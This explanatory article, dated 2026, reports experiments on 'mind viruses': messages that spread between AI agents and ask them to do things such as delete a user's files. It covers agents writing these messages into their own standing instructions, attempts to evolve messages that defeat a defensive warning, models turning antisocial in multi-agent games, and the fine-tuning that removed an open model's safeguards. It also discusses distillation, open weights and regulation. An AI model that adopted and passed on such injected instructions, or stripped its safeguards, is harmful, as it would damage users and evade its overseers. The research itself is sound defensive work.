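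Some ideologies lasted for ten handovers with their content mostly intact. Others spread just as well while their content faded. A message about American dominance turned into one about the agents' dependence on a type of computer and operating system, and a message about AI rights lost the part about rights. In the terms of the Price equation, selection favoured whatever got passed on, and transmission degraded the rest. Guo and colleagues saw similar losses when models kept rewriting skills, but in that case the agents that used the skills got worse at their tasks.

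The researchers also tested messages that asked agents to do something, ranging from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files. These spread at a fairly steady rate from one handover to the next. How well an agent passed a message on depended heavily on where it had stored it:

| Agent passing on the message | Succeeded | Sender failed to pass it on | Receiver didn't adopt it |
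|---|---|---|---|
| The original agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Stored it in standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Stored it in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that stored the message in an ordinary file often overlooked or ignored it the next time they ran, so an agent that can rewrite its own standing instructions is easier to turn into a carrier for it.

Newer and more capable models mostly resisted. Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the message in its instructions, it deleted the message and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when it started with no instructions. But GPT-5.4, which had been immune to AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5 to these requests for action. The researchers developed the action messages against Haiku, so other models might be vulnerable to messages developed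 against them.

Ideas spread more easily among idle agents than busy ones, mainly because busy agents got distracted by their work and forgot to pass the message on. Agents were also more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network.

### A short warning

The most effective protection was a paragraph in the agent's standing instructions that explained what mind viruses are and told the agent not to comply with requests that came with an instruction to pass them on. With this warning, none of the action messages spread. Some protected agents persuaded the carrier to clean up its instructions.

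The researchers then tried to defeat the warning on Haiku 4.5 with more than 150 new messages over 15 generations. None got past the first handover. The warning works well partly because these messages had to include an open request to be copied, and agents were warned to look for such requests. A message that could spread without a request might get through, but the search wasn't designed to find such a message.

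A warning like this won't protect agents from every bad influence. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had groups of three models play games in which each could cooperate or betray the others, and gave them personality questionnaires before and after. Although nobody had designed a message to spread, two of the four models tested, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, became markedly more antisocial, especially when one opponent had instructions to win by any means.

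Repeating the models' original instructions during play often made this worse. DeepSeek's score for agreeableness, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.15 in games with a malicious opponent and by 0.29 in games where the researchers repeated the instructions. The score didn't change when they also told the model to adhere to questionnaire statements that matched traits on which it had scored highly before the game. One statement for agreeableness was about treating people with kindness. The original instructions began by describing the model as a competitive player, so repeating them may have encouraged it to compete. The mind-virus warning, by contrast, named the behaviour that agents should refuse.

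### The reproduction number

Whether an idea keeps spreading depends on how many agents each carrier meets as well as how persuasive it is. Epidemiologists combine the two in the *reproduction number* R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. If a carrier meets c new agents and each adopts the idea with probability p, then

R = c × p

With ten contacts and a 5 per cent chance of adoption, R is 0.5. One carrier leads on average to half a new carrier, which leads to a quarter, and so on. The average outbreak, including the first case, is

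1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2

Most outbreaks would be smaller than the average of two, because the chance that none of the first ten contacts adopts the idea is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A few longer chains raise the average.

The 5 per cent is based on messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved to overcome the warning. The best of these got through to a first agent about that often, but none spread any further, so the example overstates how well the virus spreads. Without a warning, a carrier with the message in its standing instructions passed it on 55 per cent of the time. At that rate, two contacts per carrier give an R of 1.1, and the number of cases grows on average whenever R is above 1. Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same threshold as a number of contacts, saying that an idea tends to spread exponentially if each carrier meets more than 1/p agents.

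The formula also gives a rough idea of how many agents need the warning. With ten contacts and a 55 per cent chance of adoption, R is 5.5. If a share v of agents is immune and agents meet at random, R falls to 5.5 × (1 − v), which is below 1 only if more than 82 per cent are immune. In practice, agents don't meet at random, so a company whose agents all run the same susceptible model without the warning could have an outbreak even if most agents elsewhere were immune. In a small group, though, carriers soon run out of new agents to persuade.

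### Real networks

An agent carrying an idea may reach thousands of others with one post on a social network, but each reader is much less likely to adopt it. The researchers built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, and tried to evolve messages that would spread there. Messages alone failed because agents were warier and other posts diluted the effect. The researchers got moderate spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents only by combining a message with conventional malware.

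They also searched about 700,000 posts from the real Moltbook, up to 18 March 2026, after removing a large spam campaign. They found roughly 2,000 posts that tried to get other agents to spread something, but no clear case of an agent picking up an idea and passing it on to another. In the most prominent case, seven accounts with synchronized posts produced most of the activity, and the few agents that had joined in stopped soon after those accounts did. A mock religion called Crustafarianism attracted more independent posts, though people who had heard of it elsewhere may have prompted some of them. The researchers call this a rough analysis, and a search for telltale phrases would miss an idea that spread without them.

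Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat. A useful one takes effort to develop and may not work on another model, and an attacker usually has easier options, such as flooding a network with automated posts. They expect mind viruses to become more attractive to attackers if companies build large internal networks in which only a few agents deal with outsiders, because an attacker might then need a message that travels through several agents to reach one with valuable permissions. A mind virus would also be hard to remove. A marketplace can withdraw a malicious skill from one place, but the owners of an infected network would have to reset most of its agents at about the same time, or the remaining carriers could reinfect the others.

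## Shared text, distillation and open weights compared, as of December 2026

A bad idea is hard to remove from a network of agents because each agent keeps its own copy. Student models and downloaded weights raise the same problem in different forms. Shared text, distillation and open weights also differ in what people can inspect and in who pays.

| | Shared text | Distillation | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
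| What the receiver gets | Instructions or code | Behaviour learned from a teacher's outputs | All of a model's parameters |
| Can people read it? | Yes | They can read the training data, but not what the student learned from it | No, it is only numbers |
| Which models can use it? | Any that can follow the text, with uneven results | Any that somebody can train | The receiver gets the model itself |
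| How exact is the copy? | Exact until an agent rewrites it, but its effect varies by model | Approximate | Exact until somebody trains it further |
| Cost | Small, but due at every use | Mostly due once, in training | Copying is nearly free, but the receiver pays to run the model |
| How to test it | Run each receiving model with and without the text | Test the finished student, including for traits nobody intended | Test the released model, and again after any change |
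| Can the publisher withdraw it? | From the server, but not from agents that saved it | Only whoever runs the student can | From the website, but not from people who downloaded it |

### What reading can catch

The best argument for shared text is that people can read it. If a timeout fix includes an instruction to retry forever, a programmer can find that line and delete it, whereas a student model that has learned the same behavior has no such line to delete.

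Someone still has to read the shared text, and at one minute each, the 792,481 Capsules in the March snapshot of EvoMap's Hub would take one person more than six years of full-time work. An owner only needs to read the few that their own agent loads, which is manageable, but agents in automatic mode don't wait for the owner to read them.

A careful reader can also understand every line of a strategy and still fail to predict its effect, which depends on r, the task x and the model's parameters θ. The reader sees only r. When Shao's team put strategies collected from ordinary software problems into a model's context, the model refused far fewer malicious requests. A reader who doesn't know the right algorithm won't notice that a Gene recommends the wrong one. Owners can read every Gene, but they can't read the obfuscated code that EvoMap's client uses to choose between them.

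Reading the training data helps less with distillation, because subliminal learning can pass on a trait through data that looks clean. Weights can't be read like text, but outside researchers can test the same published file for years, whereas a company can change or retire a model that it runs on its own servers.

### Paying at every use, or once

At an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens, a million uses of a 230-token Gene cost $230, and a million uses of a 2,500-token skill cost $2,500.

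Here, one use means one call to the model. Agents usually resend their whole context at every step, so keeping the skill loaded for a 30-step job takes 75,000 tokens, which cost 7.5 cents. The cost would be lower with a provider that charges less for repeated text.

Distillation moves the cost to training. The developer pays for the teacher's answers, the training run and the tests, and the student then needs no extra text. If these came to $500, distillation would pay for itself after 200,000 uses of the skill, or about 2.2 million uses of the Gene. The developer also has to pay again when a better base model comes out, while the new model can load the old text.

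Saving the prompt tokens that one strategy takes up is rarely a good reason to distil it. Distilling into a smaller student model saves much more because every token costs less. If a job uses 20,000 input tokens and the student costs $0.10 per million instead of $1, it saves 1.8 cents per job, or $18,000 over a million jobs.

With open weights, the original developer has already paid for training, but the receiver needs storage and hardware. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with about a kilobyte for a Gene.

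Mistakes can easily cost more than any of these costs. If a skill causes one extra failure per hundred jobs, and each failure costs $1 to fix, a million jobs cost an extra $10,000, four times the price of the skill's tokens.

### A flaw found after 10,000 copies

Suppose somebody discovers that a popular timeout fix also retries payments, so that some customers pay twice. By then 10,000 agents have fetched it.

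After the publisher revokes the fix, the Hub stops offering it, but the 10,000 saved copies remain. EvoMap promises that upgrades to its client never overwrite an agent's local store. This protects owners' work, but it also means that a routine update won't remove the flawed fix. A recovery command that downloads everything an agent has bought could even restore the fix, unless the Hub leaves out revoked records.

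Suppose 500 of the agents altered the fix, which gave their versions new identifiers. EvoMap warns all 10,000 owners, and 80 per cent search for the original identifier and delete what they find. That removes 7,600 of the 9,500 exact copies. The other 1,900 remain, along with all 500 altered versions. Deleting a record doesn't repair programs that agents have already changed, so the owners still have to find and remove the retry code.

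Suppose a developer has trained a student on records of agents using the fix, and 10,000 customers use that student over the internet. The developer can switch them all back to an older model at once, which no publisher on the Hub can do. Repairing the student takes longer, because the developer has to work out which records caused the habit and retrain without them, and methods for tracing a trait to its training examples have had mixed results. In the meantime, an instruction never to retry payments may be enough. Dang's students almost never deleted anything when a task explicitly forbade it, so shared text can sometimes patch a flaw that came from distillation.

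The teacher model's owner has far less control. It can close the accounts that collected the model's answers, but the answers are already on somebody else's computers.

If published weights have a flaw, the developer can replace the file with a corrected one. But anyone who downloaded the old file can keep running it offline, and can use it to train new models that carry the flaw under other names. The licence often gives the developer no way to stop them. Apache 2.0, a common choice for open models, grants permission irrevocably.

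People can also undo a correction. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, researchers used $500 of fine-tuning to remove the safeguards from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the model seems to have kept nearly all its abilities.

These cases suggest that whether a skill can be withdrawn depends more on who holds the copy than on its form. A company whose agents load skills from its own server at the start of each session can withdraw a skill overnight, but its agents lose all their skills whenever that server is down.

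### When shared text becomes training data

A developer can turn a strategy into weights on purpose. A model answers a set of tasks with the strategy r in its context, and a student trains to give the same answers without it. Researchers call this context distillation. Training looks for parameters θ′ such that

p_θ′(y | x) ≈ p_θ(y | x, r)

for the tasks in the training set. The student no longer needs to load r.

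The same thing can happen unintentionally, because the record of an agent's session can include both the strategies it loaded and what it did next. Companies now collect and sell such records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic also accuses Xiaomi of saving its customers' conversations and coding sessions, many of them run through agent programs such as OpenClaw, and replaying them through Claude to produce training data. The replayed sessions contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of users.

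OpenClaw agents load skills from ClawHub, so some of those sessions probably contained text from public skills. A strategy could then go full circle:

1. An agent fetches a timeout fix and uses it.
2. A company trains a student on the session record.
3. The company publishes the student's weights.
4. Agents built on those weights meet a timeout, write down the fix in their own words and publish it.

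Nobody has documented a strategy passing from shared text into model weights and back into shared text. If this happens, revoking the original fix won't affect the later versions, and its signature won't help anyone trace them. Agreement between agents would also be weaker evidence that a repair works, because a hundred agents built on one published model may all have inherited it from a single Capsule.

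### The laboratories' complaints about distillation

AI companies routinely distil their own models, so their complaints are about distillation done without permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates authorised from adversarial distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) and warns that the adversarial kind can copy a model's capabilities without its safety measures. OpenAI's definition, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026), covers any systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to improve another. Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation is narrower because it also requires the campaign to be covert and on an industrial scale.

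Anthropic first accused specific companies in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September figures were much higher:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
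| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The counts don't measure how much the student models learned. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers. It found that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, but others may never have reached a training set. Zhipu used Claude mostly to clean up reasoning it had already collected. The figures for Alibaba also grew quickly. Lawfare describes an earlier letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

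The US government backed the companies in September. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six Chinese companies and call distillation the core of their AI development. Some of the advisory's claims don't make sense. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, in August and September 2025. It also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot exploited, though OpenAI had published that model's weights under the Apache licence.

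China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said that distillation is a neutral technique US companies also use, according to *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (Xinhua, 2026). Some independent observers also wanted better evidence. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who saw no proof that Moonshot had distilled its new model. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for linking part of a campaign to people at Moonshot. Anthropic has since given much more detail about accounts, dates and methods, but outsiders can't check the server records behind it. Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors.

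The companies' safety argument is stronger than their claim to ownership, but it is too simple. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards don't transfer to a distilled model. That is true of the filters that run alongside a model, but a student model may inherit some of its teacher's own caution, though probably not enough to rely on. Tang and Yen found that students can pick up a teacher's attitude to risk from correct answers about science.

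In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented distillation as a safety issue and described the company's defences. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI found student models learned coding and security work better from a model's exact reasoning than from summaries, so it hides the reasoning. Attempts to extract it from earlier messages succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. Hiding it to prevent copying therefore makes agents harder to supervise.

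Another defence, which the US agencies advise, is for companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers without knowing it. If the customer's agent saved and published lessons from those answers, the errors would spread to other agents.

### Evolver and Hermes

EvoMap made a similar complaint about its own software in April 2026, when it accused Nous Research, an American AI laboratory, of copying the design of Evolver in Hermes Agent. Liu (2026), in *China's EvoMap Changes AI Agent's License After Accusing Nous Research*, reports EvoMap's claims that the ten steps of the two programs' main loops matched one to one, that Hermes had replaced 12 groups of terms with its own, and that Nous had given Evolver no credit in seven public documents.

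Nous Research replied on social media, "We are the pioneers. Delete your account," then removed the post. Co-founder Teknium later wrote that he had never heard of EvoMap's project. Nous Research's *Darwinian Evolver*, the documentation for an optional Hermes skill with a confusingly similar name, does credit its method to another company, Imbue, but this doesn't settle where the rest of Hermes came from.

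EvoMap searched two Hermes code repositories and found no direct traces of Evolver's code, according to the investment firm Merkle3s Capital, which considers this typical of a program that an AI has rewritten in another programming language. But the search would also have found no traces if Nous had written Hermes independently. The matching loops are better evidence of copying, depending on which steps match. Many learning agents extract signals from their logs and store what worked, and Voyager was already saving working programs in 2023. Evolver also chooses a "personality" template during each cycle, and a close match on such an unusual step would be harder to explain by chance.

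Fan Maowei, an engineer at EvoMap, acknowledged that the copying might have been unintentional. A coding assistant could have reproduced the design of Evolver's public code under new names, and Hermes's developers could have adopted it without knowing its origin. Hermes would then have inherited the design much as an agent inherits a rewritten Capsule, with nothing in the copy to identify the source.

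EvoMap responded by moving Evolver from the MIT licence to GPLv3 and beginning to obfuscate its core. The MIT licence lets anyone reuse the code, even in a closed product, if they keep the credit, while GPLv3 requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it open. EvoMap dates the new licence to 9 April and announced the change on 15 April. Future versions will be "source-available", which usually means people can read the code but face limits on using it. Versions already published stay free to use under their old terms.

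Neither open licence would clearly have prevented what EvoMap alleges, because copyright protects how a program is written, not the method it carries out. Strategies on the Hub have even weaker protection. A US appeals court ruled in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, so a Gene an agent wrote without human help may belong to nobody. The same reasoning makes it hard for AI companies to claim copyright in their models' answers, which is one reason they rely on terms of service.

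### Rules on open weights and shared strategies

The EU's AI Act allows developers to publish weights and exempts them from some paperwork. Under Article 53, companies that release new general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also keep technical documentation and inform businesses that build on the model, unless they publish the weights, the architecture and information about use under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

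A person who fine-tunes a published model usually takes on none of these duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, that person becomes responsible as a provider only if the change is large. The suggested threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original model, and LoRA corrections normally use far less. The Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but a provider cannot recall copies already downloaded to private computers.

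The United States has no general federal law against publishing weights. A January 2025 export rule covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not their weights are open. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, and all developers of such models to report critical safety incidents. The September advisory on distillation only makes recommendations.

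Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a rule specifically for strategies that agents share. Both regulate models, and the AI Act also regulates systems built on them, but a Gene is neither a model nor a system. Criminal law still covers a skill that steals passwords, and European privacy law covers a Capsule that contains a customer's details. The AI Act can also require a new assessment of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, after a substantial change that the first assessment didn't foresee. It doesn't settle whether loading a strategy from a stranger is such a change.

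Liability for honest mistakes is less clear. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A skill with a script might count as one if a company supplies it commercially, but the directive's preamble excludes mere information, and most Genes are probably just that. If an agent followed a stranger's Gene and destroyed someone's family photographs, that person would probably have to claim against the company that supplied the agent.
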